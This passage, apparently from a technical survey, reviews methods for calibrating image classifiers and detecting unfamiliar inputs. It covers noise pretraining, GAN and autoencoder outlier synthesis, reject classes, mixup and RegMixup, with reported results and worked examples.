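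Rocha and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a query can be far from the data and still be answerable from it. They trained models on a wave-like function that follows an exact rule. A model that had recovered the rule could answer 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. Ensembles of neural networks were confidently wrong on those queries, while distance-based measures rated them the most uncertain of all. CCU shares the fault of the distance-based measures by design, since its confidence falls with distance whether or not the training data determine the answer. For photographs, where no exact rule is available, low confidence far from the data is probably still the better default.

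Cheon and Paik (2024) revive noise training as a pretraining step in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*. They train a network on Gaussian noise with random labels before it receives any real data, an idea drawn from biology, where spontaneous neural activity shapes the brain before birth. Random labels are equivalent on average to a uniform target, because the average loss over all labels equals the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in April 2026, according to *AI Learns to Say “I'm Not Sure”*, an announcement from their university, KAIST.

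Cheon and Paik found that untrained networks already have high confidence and favour certain classes because of their random starting weights. The noise phase brought confidence close to chance, both on noise and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images the network had not yet trained on. After training on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the gap between confidence and accuracy in a six-layer network was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They also report lower confidence on out-of-distribution inputs. But the networks were small, and the theorem still applies to them because they are ReLU networks. Unlike CEDA, the method has no noise term once training on real data begins, so the loss no longer keeps confidence low.

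## Samples at the edge of the data, made by generative models

Training on noise did little for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on images of classrooms or unknown animals, perhaps because noise lies far from any photograph. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* that artificial samples should instead lie just outside the training data. The uniform-target loss in the shared objective comes from their paper.

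They reasoned that unfamiliar inputs are too varied for any training set to include a fair share of them, and that a designer rarely knows which ones a deployed classifier will meet. The edge of the training data is a much smaller region to cover, and a network that learns to be unsure all along it might also be unsure about everything further out. They offered this as an intuition, and much of the later argument has been about whether it is true.

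### A toy test with two boxes

Lee and colleagues drew their evidence from two classes of points in a plane, each following a Gaussian distribution. The classifier was a small network with two hidden layers of 500 units. They added 100 random outliers with a uniform target, drawn from a square that spanned −50 to 50 on both axes in one run and −20 to 20 in the other.

With outliers from the large square, the network stayed overconfident close to the data. With outliers from the small square, it was confident only where the labelled points were and unsure everywhere else in the large square, including where no outliers were used in training.

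Much of the difference comes from density. A hundred points give one per 100 square units in the large square and one per 16 in the small one. Lee and colleagues expect that enough outliers from the large square would work just as well, and 625 would match the density of the small one. Drawing that many is easy in two dimensions. But for a digit image with 784 pixels, widening the box by the same factor of 2.5 multiplies the number of samples needed by $2.5^{784}$, or about $10^{312}$. Even the small box would take too many samples to fill, so outliers for images have to be placed more precisely than sampling from a box allows.

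### Training the generator and the classifier together

To place them, Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. Ordinary GAN training continues until the discriminator can no longer tell generated images from real ones. That would be no use here, because the samples should not look like typical members of the known classes. So Lee and colleagues added a term to the generator's loss and trained all three networks on one objective:

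$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{in}}\bigl[-\log q(y|x)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{G}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,q(\cdot|x))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{p_{in}}\bigl[\log D(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{p_{G}}\bigl[\log(1-D(x))\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $p_G$ for the distribution of generated images. The cross-entropy term trains the classifier on real images. The two terms that contain $D$ are the ordinary GAN loss, which the discriminator raises by scoring real images high and generated ones low. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator scores as real.

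The divergence term, weighted by $\beta$, appears in both the classifier's loss and the generator's. The classifier lowers it by becoming less confident on the generated images, while the generator lowers it by producing images on which the classifier is already unsure.

The pull between these terms is what should put the samples at the edge. The table gives the generator's loss, $\log(1-D)$ plus the divergence, for four invented samples with ten classes and $\beta = 1$:

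| Where the sample lies | $D$ | $\log(1-D)$ | Divergence | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a class | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| Edge of the data | 0.4 | −0.51 | 0.10 | −0.41 |
| Far away, classifier unsure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Far away, classifier confident | 0 | 0 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

Training moves the generator to the edge of the data, where the loss is lowest. The loss is highest in distant regions where the classifier is confident, so training steers the generator away from the regions that most need correcting.

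Each round of training updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier. Lee and colleagues state that these updates always lower the objective, so training must converge. But the discriminator's update raises the objective, so the argument doesn't hold. GAN training in general can cycle or stall.

*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) makes one change: its generator raises the loss that Lee and colleagues' generator lowers. The generator therefore does best with samples from the last row of the table, which are clearly not real but on which the classifier is confident. As the classifier learns to be unsure on these samples, the loss on them falls, which pushes the generator toward other samples on which the classifier is confident. This resembles the search for the worst point near a noise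 image in adversarial confidence enhanced training, except that a network does the searching and can start anywhere.

They trained both kinds of GAN on handwritten characters. Lee and colleagues' version produced what looked like whole characters, while theirs produced well-defined fragments. A classifier trained on the fragments detected pictures of clothing almost as well as one trained on the clothing pictures. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, their samples improved AUROC over the edge samples by about 12% on average across three collections of unfamiliar images. The short paper does not report calibration, but the result suggests that the classifier gains more from samples that expose its errors than from samples on which it is already unsure.

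### What the edge samples achieved

Lee and colleagues tested their method on VGGNet, a 13-layer network. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that a confidence threshold rejected when it was set to accept 95% of familiar ones, which is 100 minus the FPR95. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes. The last column is for classifiers that also trained with a uniform target on real images from another dataset, which was CIFAR-10 for the house-number classifier and SVHN for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Asterisks mark results where the test images came from that same dataset.

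| Trained on | Tested on | Plain | GAN samples | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 90.1 | 99.9* |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 25.4 | 99.8* |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 35.0 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 39.1 | 10.5 |

The GAN samples helped in every row. Detection of LSUN scenes rose from 46.3% to 98.9% for the classifier trained on house numbers (SVHN), and from 14.0% to 39.1% for the one trained on CIFAR-10, which still missed about three scenes in five. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, going from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and staying at 93.8% on SVHN.

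The column for real outliers shows that what a classifier learns from one kind of outlier may not carry over to others. After training on house numbers as outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier detected 99.8% of new house numbers, but its detection of scenes fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers detected all the outliers it was tested on, including Gaussian noise. Lee and colleagues read these results as support for training on outliers close to the data, and they found real photographs more useful than synthetic noise. The variety of the training outliers seems at least as good an explanation. CIFAR-10 contains animals, vehicles and many backgrounds, whereas SVHN, the house-number dataset, contains digits on walls, and animals and vehicles are no closer to a house number than another house number would be.

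A GAN can satisfy its objective with a narrow range of images, so in a follow-up they added a penalty, the pull-away term, that pushes the images in a batch to differ from each other. With this penalty, the CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of LSUN rose from 39.1% to 49.1% and of TinyImageNet from 35.0% to 44.8%, but its detection of house numbers dropped from 25.4% to 13.2%. They considered the gains too uncertain to justify the extra complexity.

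The gains may be smaller than they look, for two reasons. First, the plain CIFAR-10 classifier was weak. Its AUROC on LSUN was 0.407, worse than chance, so it was usually more confident about an LSUN scene than about a CIFAR-10 test photograph. On house numbers its AUROC was 0.466, while the plain CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues, which was also more accurate, reached 0.850. Second, Lee and colleagues tuned the weight $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset, which nobody would have if the unfamiliar inputs were truly unknown.

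Joint training modestly improved calibration on ordinary test images, reducing ECE from 18.5% to 14.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.3% to 5.1% on SVHN. Temperature scaling, which needs no artificial samples, reduced the plain CIFAR-10 classifier's ECE to 7.1%, and combining the two methods brought it to 6.2%. Edge samples therefore help mainly on unfamiliar inputs. For calibration on familiar inputs alone, temperature scaling takes less computation.

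### Does low confidence spread outward?

Vernekar and colleagues argued against the underlying intuition in April 2019, before proposing their own construction. They trained a classifier on two Gaussian classes, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), with uniform targets for outliers near the data. The classifier still became arbitrarily confident far from the data.

The ReLU theorem explains the failure, because the output far from the data can stay uniform only if all the class scores change at exactly the same rate. Uniform targets at the edge make the scores equal there but do little to constrain how fast each one changes beyond it.

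The ray that runs to the right through the centre of the second class, at $x = 10$, passes through outliers at $x = 14$ and $x = 16$. Suppose the gap between the two class scores falls from 5 at the centre to 0 at $x = 14$, then rises to 0.1 at $x = 16$. The confidence at the two outliers is 0.50 and 0.52, so the training loss there is almost zero. But if the gap keeps growing by 0.05 per unit, it reaches 5 again at $x = 114$, where the confidence is 0.993, the same as at the centre of the class.

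This also explains how the toy test with two boxes could look so convincing. The plot extended only to 50, two and a half times as far out as the outliers, which is too near for a slow drift in the scores to show.

As a remedy, Vernekar and colleagues proposed a reject class, an extra output for "none of the known classes" that serves as the label for every outlier. The theorem still applies, so some class still reaches a confidence of 1 far from the data, but that class can now be the reject class. This only requires the reject class to have the highest rate, whereas a uniform output requires all the rates to be equal.

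On the same ray, suppose the reject score is 4 below the score of the correct class at $x = 10$ and 4 above it at $x = 14$. If both scores keep changing at their current rates, the reject score leads by 16 at $x = 20$ and its lead keeps growing, so the extrapolation that caused the problem with the uniform target now produces the right answer.

This holds only in directions where training on outliers has made the reject score overtake the others. In a direction without outliers, one of the known classes may still have the highest rate, so covering the edge well matters more with a reject class. Vernekar and colleagues also compared the two targets with outliers spread over the whole space, and neither was clearly better. That fits the explanation, because such outliers leave no empty region in which to extrapolate.

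### Reject class or uniform target

Lee and colleagues had already compared a reject class with a uniform target, which trains the classifier to give outliers equal probability for every class, and found the reject class worse. With house numbers as the training outliers for CIFAR-10, both methods detected new house numbers almost perfectly. On LSUN scenes, however, the classifier with a reject class detected 0.0%, compared with 10.5% for the uniform target. Its AUROC was 0.056, because it almost always gave scenes a lower reject probability than CIFAR-10 test photographs. The reject class had apparently learned to recognize only house numbers, and Lee and colleagues concluded that an explicit class for outliers overfits to the outliers used in training.

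Bitterwolf and colleagues later showed that results depend heavily on which output is compared with the threshold. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ is real rather than a training outlier. The ideal classifier with a reject class gives that class probability $1-\pi(x)$ and each known class $\pi(x)$ times its true probability. Dividing the reject probability equally among the $K$ known classes yields the ideal output for the uniform target. So in the ideal case the reject class loses no information, and it separates doubt about whether the input is real from doubt about its class, which the uniform target merges.

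Lee and colleagues used the reject probability alone as their filter. This probability depends entirely on how the input compares with the training outliers. Suppose an unfamiliar animal resembles none of them, so that $\pi$ is 0.95, and the classifier gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each. The reject probability is only 0.05, so the filter accepts the animal. The highest probability among the known classes is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, which is low enough for a sensible threshold to reject the animal.

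Experiments on CIFAR-10, with a broad collection of real photographs as the outliers, show the trade-off. The two scores come from the same trained network:

| Test inputs | FPR95 with reject probability | FPR95 with highest known class |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 55.2 |

The reject probability did better on plainly different images but much worse on similar ones, where it was behind the plain classifier's 60.4%. Bitterwolf and colleagues also averaged the FPR95 over five combinations of training data and outliers. The average was 60.8% for plain classifiers, 19.5% for the uniform target, and 19.3% or 19.6% for the reject class, depending on the score, so the choice of target hardly mattered when training was identical. When nothing is known about the unfamiliar inputs, they recommend combining the highest known-class probability with either the reject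 class or a separate detector that shares the classifier's network.

These experiments differ from the dispute over edge samples because their outliers were large collections of varied photographs, the closest that images come to filling the space, and all test images had valid pixel values. Vernekar and colleagues had also found a tie under such conditions in two dimensions. These results do not settle which target is better when the outliers are few, synthetic and close to the data.

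### Steps at right angles to the data

Vernekar and colleagues also criticized the generator. To show that their GAN samples surround the data, Lee and colleagues had used a toy example with a classifier they had already trained on outliers from a box around the data, so it already had the information the GAN was supposed to supply.

Vernekar and colleagues repeated the exercise without this help, using two classes on diagonally opposite parts of a sphere's surface. Even after much tuning, the GAN's samples near the data followed only part of the edge and varied little. They suspect this is because a generator can satisfy the loss by finding a single stretch of the edge where the classifier is unsure.

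Their alternative, published in October 2019, computes directions that lead away from the data instead of relying on a generator to find them. It works as follows for MNIST digits.

1. Train a conditional variational autoencoder on the real images. This is a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image of 784 pixels into eight numbers, and a decoder $g$ rebuilds the image from those numbers and the class label. As the eight numbers vary, the decoder's output traces out an eight-dimensional surface, which serves as the estimate of the data manifold for that class.
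2. Take a training image $x$, encode it, and compute the Jacobian $J$ of the decoder at that point. This is a table with 784 rows and eight columns. Each column records how the pixels change when one of the eight numbers changes slightly, so the columns are directions along the surface.
3. Find the left null space of $J$, the set of all vectors $v$ with $J^{\top}v = 0$. These vectors are at right angles to every column, so they lead straight off the surface. They make up a space of 784 − 8 = 776 dimensions.
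4. Pick a random $v$ of length 1 from that space and a random step length $t$ between 0.1 and 1.0. The outlier is $\tilde{x} = x + t\,v$.

For example, suppose the data lie on the circle of radius 1 in the plane, and the decoder maps an angle $z$ to the point $(\cos z, \sin z)$. The decoder's Jacobian is the single column $(-\sin z, \cos z)$. At the data point $(0.6, 0.8)$, this is $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which points along the circle. A vector $(v_1, v_2)$ is in the left null space if $-0.8\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2 = 0$. The only such vectors of length 1 are $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points straight outward, and $(-0.6, -0.8)$, which points straight inward.

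A step of 0.5 outward ends at $(0.9, 1.2)$, which is 0.5 from the circle. A step of the same length along the tangent ends at $(0.2, 1.1)$, only 0.12 from the circle. Step length matters too, because an inward step of 2 crosses the disc and lands on the circle again at $(-0.6, -0.8)$, where it would be an ordinary data point with the wrong label.

A sample can also be an outlier without leaving the manifold. If the real data fill only a quarter of the circle, a point on the empty part is an outlier, but no perpendicular step from the data will reach it. Vernekar and colleagues therefore also generated samples on the manifold, at the edge of the data where examples are sparse. They fitted a Gaussian to the encoded images of each class, found the ellipsoid around its mean that contains 95% of the training images, drew random points from the ellipsoid's surface, and decoded them into images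 that look like distorted digits. Because 5% of the training images lie outside the ellipsoid, the classifier is also given the reject label for samples close to genuine but unusual handwriting.

The perpendicular samples also have a weakness, which is that they teach the classifier to reject slightly speckled but legible digits. The steps mostly alter background pixels, because the background hardly varies among real digits and the normal directions therefore point there. A step of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by only about 0.036, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Vernekar and colleagues report that accuracy on clean test images hardly changed (99.0% before and 98.9% after for digits), but they don't report accuracy on slightly noisy images, where the harm from such training would show.

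The uncertainty about the manifold's dimension also affects this method. If the higher estimates for MNIST are closer to the truth than eight, real digits vary along dozens of the 776 directions that the method treats as normal to the manifold.

### How the two constructions compare

Vernekar and colleagues trained a classifier with a reject class on both kinds of samples and compared it with the GAN method. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey images of clothing in ten classes. "Sphere" refers to random points at the same distance from the origin as the brightest training image, and many of these points have values that no valid image has. The figures are FPR95 in per cent, and lower is better.

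| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Plain confidence | GAN method | Autoencoder samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All digits | Handwritten letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
| Clothing | Digits | 84.5 | 87.4 | 4.1 |
| Clothing | Sphere | 97.2 | 99.3 | 0.6 |
| Clothing, classes 0–4 | Clothing, classes 5–9 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 19.7 |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 23.0 |

The gains are very large where the unfamiliar images come from a different dataset. But the GAN method did slightly worse than plain confidence in four of the five rows. This is hard to reconcile with the consistent gains its inventors reported on colour photographs. Competitors ran this comparison, and GANs are sensitive to tuning, so the implementation may explain some of the deficit.

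Separating digits 0–4 from 5–9 is the hardest kind of case, since the unfamiliar images have the same pen strokes, size and background as the familiar ones. The autoencoder samples did not help here. With them, 23.0% of the unknown digits got through, compared with 18.2% for plain confidence and 15.7% for an ordinary network with dropout left on at test time, averaged over several runs. A classifier cannot learn much about a clean 9 from speckled backgrounds, and the samples at the edge of the data evidently did not stand in for one either. The samples did help on the split of the clothing classes, where 19.7% got through, compared with 73.5% for plain confidence. Whether they help with unknown classes from the same source therefore seems to depend on the data.

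The Mahalanobis detector, which uses no artificial samples, was competitive in some tests. It measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of each class. When clothing was familiar, it let through only 2.4% of the digits, but when digits were familiar, it let through 94.2% of the clothing. The best argument for the autoencoder samples is that they never failed that badly.

The experiments don't show why the samples work. Vernekar and colleagues changed both the samples and the training target from those of the GAN method, so the improvement could come from better coverage of the edge, the reject class, or both. They mention a substantial gain from the rim samples but give no figures for either kind of sample alone. They also chose the step lengths and other settings partly by performance on two of the unfamiliar datasets in their results (the letters, for the clothing classifier).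 All their images were small and grey, and they left colour photographs, on which the GAN method had been demonstrated, for later work.

Perpendicular steps also require more samples to cover the edge as images grow. For a digit, sampling the edge thoroughly around each training image would take many random mixtures of 776 directions. A colour image of CIFAR-10's size has 3,072 pixel values, so a surface of the same dimension would leave more than 3,000 directions. Vernekar and colleagues found that a few samples per image were enough in practice, which suggests that the network generalises across directions.

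### Later versions of the edge idea

*UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) still uses a GAN but trains it on the compressed codes of an autoencoder, which is trained first and then frozen. Oberdiek and colleagues question whether training on edge samples carries over to distant regions, and they note that earlier GANs could not follow the edge of data that form several separate clusters. Their generator also takes the class label as input, and each class gets its own ring of samples. A further term in the generator's loss spreads the samples out by maximising the angles between them as seen from a real example, to address the lack of variety that Vernekar and colleagues had observed.

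Their classifier replaces the softmax with one independent output per class, each estimating whether the input belongs to that class, so all of them can be low at once. This works like a reject class but needs no extra output. It also distinguishes inputs between two classes, which get moderate values from both, from unfamiliar inputs, which get low values from all.

Oberdiek and colleagues report better detection and higher accuracy than earlier GAN-based classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The generated samples did not significantly change the calibration error. This result and the small ECE gains of the original GAN method suggest that edge samples mainly affect how a classifier handles unfamiliar inputs and do little to improve its probabilities on familiar ones.

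Researchers still disagree about how far outliers should be from the data. *BOOD* (2025) places them nearby. It starts from features close to the boundary between two classes, moves them in the direction that raises the classifier's loss until the predicted class changes, continues for a few more steps, and decodes the result into an image. That boundary is not the edge of the data in Lee and colleagues' sense, since a feature that has just crossed it may be in the neighbouring class. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) looks for directions in which a network's features hardly vary, much as the perpendicular steps do with pixels. *ARES* (2025) places its outliers as far from the data as possible.

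## Interpolation between training examples

Generating outliers with a GAN or an autoencoder requires training extra networks. Averaging two training images takes one line of code, and the result also tends to lie off the data manifold, because a photograph of a cat averaged with one of a truck looks like neither. The best-known method of this kind is mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced to improve accuracy. Later work studied its effect on confidence.

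Mixup draws two training examples at random and blends their inputs and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $y_i$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so a 70:30 blend of a cat and a truck has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 truck". The training program draws $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, at random from the Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, every proportion is equally likely, and one blend in five is at least 90% one image. That share rises to about two in three with $\alpha = 0.2$, while with $\alpha = 20$ most blends are close to even.

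Mixup usually trains the network only on blends. With $\alpha = 1$, it cut the test error of an 18-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy, but large values made the network underfit. Zhang and colleagues found that blending only images of the same class did not bring the same gains.

### How far a blend leaves the manifold

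If the data manifold is again the circle of radius 1, the midpoint of two points on it separated by an angle $\theta$ lies $\cos(\theta/2)$ from the centre, and so $1-\cos(\theta/2)$ inside the circle.

| Angle between the two points | Distance from midpoint to circle |
|---|---|
| 10° | 0.004 |
| 45° | 0.08 |
| 90° | 0.29 |
| 180° | 1 |

For small angles the gap is about $\theta^2/8$ (with $\theta$ in radians), so doubling the separation makes it roughly four times as large. Uneven blends fall closer to the circle. For two points 90° apart, a 90:10 blend lies 0.09 inside it.

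Blends of similar examples are therefore close to real data, and where the manifold is flat, they stay on it. *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025) argues against using mixup to create outliers because random blends may lie near or within the real data. In the circle example, all blends fall inside the circle, whereas the perpendicular steps of Vernekar and colleagues go both inward and outward. No amount of blending puts samples in the region beyond the data, where the ReLU theorem predicts rising confidence.

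### Three labels for the same blend

A designer can attach different labels to the same blended image. The table shows the highest probability that each label trains a ten-class network to assign to any known class.

| Label | 50:50 blend of a cat and a truck | 10:90 blend |
|---|---|---|
| Blend of the two labels (mixup) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Uniform over the ten classes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reject class | 0 | 0 |

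Mixup's label trains the network to divide its probability between two classes and give the other eight zero, so the network never learns that an input might belong to no class. A uniform target or a reject class can teach it that. But a person would call the 10:90 blend a truck with a faint smudge over it, and training the network to reject that image would probably lower its confidence on real trucks. These two targets therefore suit near-even blends of dissimilar examples. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes MixOE, a variant that blends training images with real outliers instead.

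Mixup can still produce a uniform output where many blends coincide, because the best output there is the average of their labels. If ten classes occupy ten equal arcs of the circle, the centre is the midpoint of every pair of opposite points, so the average label there is 0.1 for each class. Images have thousands of pixels, so their blends seldom coincide, and the output between them depends on how the network interpolates.

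### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tested whether mixup makes confidence more trustworthy. They trained several kinds of network on image datasets up to the size of ImageNet, and on three collections of text, where they blended the vectors that represent words. Their results for an 18-layer ResNet show how much depends on $\alpha$:

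| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |

Moderate blending reduced ECE slightly. Strong blending barely changed accuracy but made the network under-confident, so its ECE was much worse than with ordinary training.

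To find out why mixup improved calibration, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images but gave each blend the full label of the nearer image. The improvement disappeared, so they attributed it to the softened labels. Mixup's benefit also lasted through long training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the training loss of ordinary networks had reached zero, while the calibration error of mixup networks showed no upward trend.

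To test unfamiliar inputs, they trained a 16-layer network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and evaluated it on Gaussian noise and on ImageNet classes absent from the training data. Mixup raised the AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3% on the unknown classes and from 73.3% to 95.9% on noise. As with the noise training of Hein and colleagues, the gain was much larger on noise than on photographs. Temperature scaling lowered the AUROC to 56.2% on the unknown classes and 54.2% on noise, both close to chance. This drop is surprisingly large for a simple rescaling of the scores, which makes the comparison with temperature scaling hard to trust.

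They also moved test images away from the training data in random directions. The ordinary network's confidence first fell and then rose again, while the mixup network's confidence fell gradually along with its accuracy. The experiment used only one architecture and one dataset, and the conditions of the ReLU theorem still hold under mixup.

Manifold mixup is a variant that blends the vectors inside a randomly chosen layer of the network (*An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, 2021). Thulasidasan and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve calibration. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, a 34-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.187 with manifold mixup and 0.03 with plain mixup. Manifold mixup needed 2,000 epochs to reach 0.03.

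### Blends that land on another class

A handwritten 1 laid over a handwritten 5 can look like an 8. Mixup labels the blend half 1 and half 5, although the training data contain almost the same image with the label 8. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) calls this manifold intrusion and proves that it does harm. Every point on the data manifold has exactly one correct class, so if a blend of two classes lands on the manifold, its mixed label contradicts the correct one. No classifier can fit both, so the network underfits.

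This problem never arises on the circle, because a chord meets the circle only at its ends, but it can arise with three points on a line. If class A has examples at −1 and 1 and class B has one at 0, the midpoint of the two A examples is the B example, and mixup labels it A. In a similar toy problem, *GenLabel* (2022) calculates that the boundary between the classes should be at 1/2 and that intruding blends move it to 7/16, which shrinks class B's region.

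Guo, Mao and Zhang responded with AdaMixUp, which trains two networks alongside the classifier. One predicts whether a blend would intrude, and the other sets the blending proportions. GenLabel keeps the blends but relabels them using generative models. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) favours blends of examples that are close together. This makes intrusion less likely, but on a curved manifold it also keeps the blends near the data, so the more local mixup is, the less useful it is as a source of outliers.

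Intrusion doesn't affect every dataset. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a case where mixup fails to minimise the ordinary training error, but proves that mixup does minimise it under mild conditions. Intrusion is probably more common among handwritten digits, which share a plain background and a few strokes, than among colour photographs.

### Calibration after temperature scaling

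*On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that a fair comparison of mixup with ordinary training has to allow for temperature scaling, since anyone who cares about calibration can apply it after training. The experiments trained four ResNets on each of four datasets, with ordinary training and with three strengths of mixup. Mixup had lower ECE than ordinary training in nearly 60% of cases before temperature scaling, but higher ECE in nearly 82% of cases afterwards.

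For a 152-layer network on CIFAR-10, mixup with $\alpha = 0.1$ lowered the ECE from 3.47% to 2.53%. After temperature scaling, the ordinary network had an ECE of 0.65% and the mixup network 1.12%. Both errors are small, so mixup mostly loses its advantage here but does no serious harm. On CIFAR-100, however, mixup with $\alpha = 0.1$ remained better after temperature scaling for all four networks, by 0.84 percentage points on average.

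Wang and colleagues trace the effect to the labels. If each blend is treated as belonging to the image with the larger share, that share averages 0.75 when $\alpha = 1$, and the other 0.25 comes from a random image. With ten equally common classes, the average label is 0.775 for the correct class and 0.025 for each of the others. Training towards such a label penalizes confidence. Temperature scaling applies one constant to every input, so if training has pushed an easy image and a hard one to the same confidence, no temperature can separate them.

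Their tests of the separate parts of mixup support this. On CIFAR-10, blending only the labels raised the ECE after temperature scaling by 0.78 points on average compared with ordinary training. Blending only the images, each with its original label, lowered it by 0.21 points but lost much of mixup's gain in accuracy. Thulasidasan and colleagues had found that blending images alone did not help calibration, but they did not use temperature scaling in that comparison, so the two results are compatible.

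As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose blending the same pair of images twice, in different proportions, and solving for the network's outputs on the original images. Suppose a network gives a score of 3.2 to an 80:20 blend and 0.8 to a 20:80 blend. If scores blend linearly, as the images do, the originals have scores of 4 and 0, and the network can train on those scores with ordinary labels. One version of this method improved both accuracy and ECE after temperature scaling, averaged over networks, on all four datasets.

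In the experiments of *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023), however, temperature scaling helped ordinary networks but left them worse calibrated than networks trained with mixup. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) accepts the finding of Wang and colleagues and looks for a better compromise between accuracy and calibration. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports that combining mixup with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, adds to the under-confidence. It proposes applying mixup only to the classes on which the network tends to be over-confident.

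### Low confidence on ordinary inputs

A network that trains only on blends hardly ever receives a clean image with a full label. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, found that such a network becomes unsure about nearly everything, ordinary images included, which makes unfamiliar inputs harder to pick out. They state that this contradicts the findings of Thulasidasan and colleagues. The table gives their results for a wide 28-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the entropy of the output as the score:

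| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 88.6% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| Mixup | 97.0% | 83.2% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| RegMixup | 97.5% | 89.6% | 96.7% | 90.2% |

Mixup lowered the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons across two architectures and two training sets. This evidence is broader than the evidence for the opposite conclusion, which comes from a single STL-10 network.

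RegMixup adds the usual loss on clean images to the loss on blended images. Including the clean images raised the best value of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to between 10 and 20, so most blends became nearly even mixtures of two images. The network learned to be confident near real images and unsure between them. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as usual.

RegMixup beat ordinary training in all 12 comparisons, but the margin varied widely. For the wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC rose by 9.6 points on house numbers but only 0.2 on CIFAR-10, whose images are much more like the training data. The objection about temperature scaling mostly doesn't apply to RegMixup. After scaling, a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 had a calibration error of 2.9% with ordinary training, 7.5% with mixup and 1.5% with RegMixup.

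Two papers from 2026 report results on plain mixup that seem to conflict but can both be true, because lower mean maximum confidence on unfamiliar inputs does not imply a higher AUROC. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, adding mixup lowered the AUROC by 3.6 points with softmax confidence as the score, but raised it by 2.5 points with a score based on distances to the nearest training examples. *Confidently Wrong*, a study of attacks that reconstruct training data, found that mixup kept confidence on unfamiliar inputs at or below that of a regular network.

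### Ambiguous samples that stay on the manifold

If the problem is unrealistic images with arbitrary labels, an alternative is to generate realistic images that really are ambiguous. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (Patel, Beluch et al., 2019) does this with a three-stage method called OMADA.

1. Train an autoencoder on the real images, together with a small classifier that works on its codes.
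2. Take the code of a training image and change it in up to 1,000 small steps until the small classifier assigns it to a chosen other class. Decode points along the path into images, and label each with the small classifier's probabilities.
3. Train the final classifier on batches that are half real images and half generated ones.

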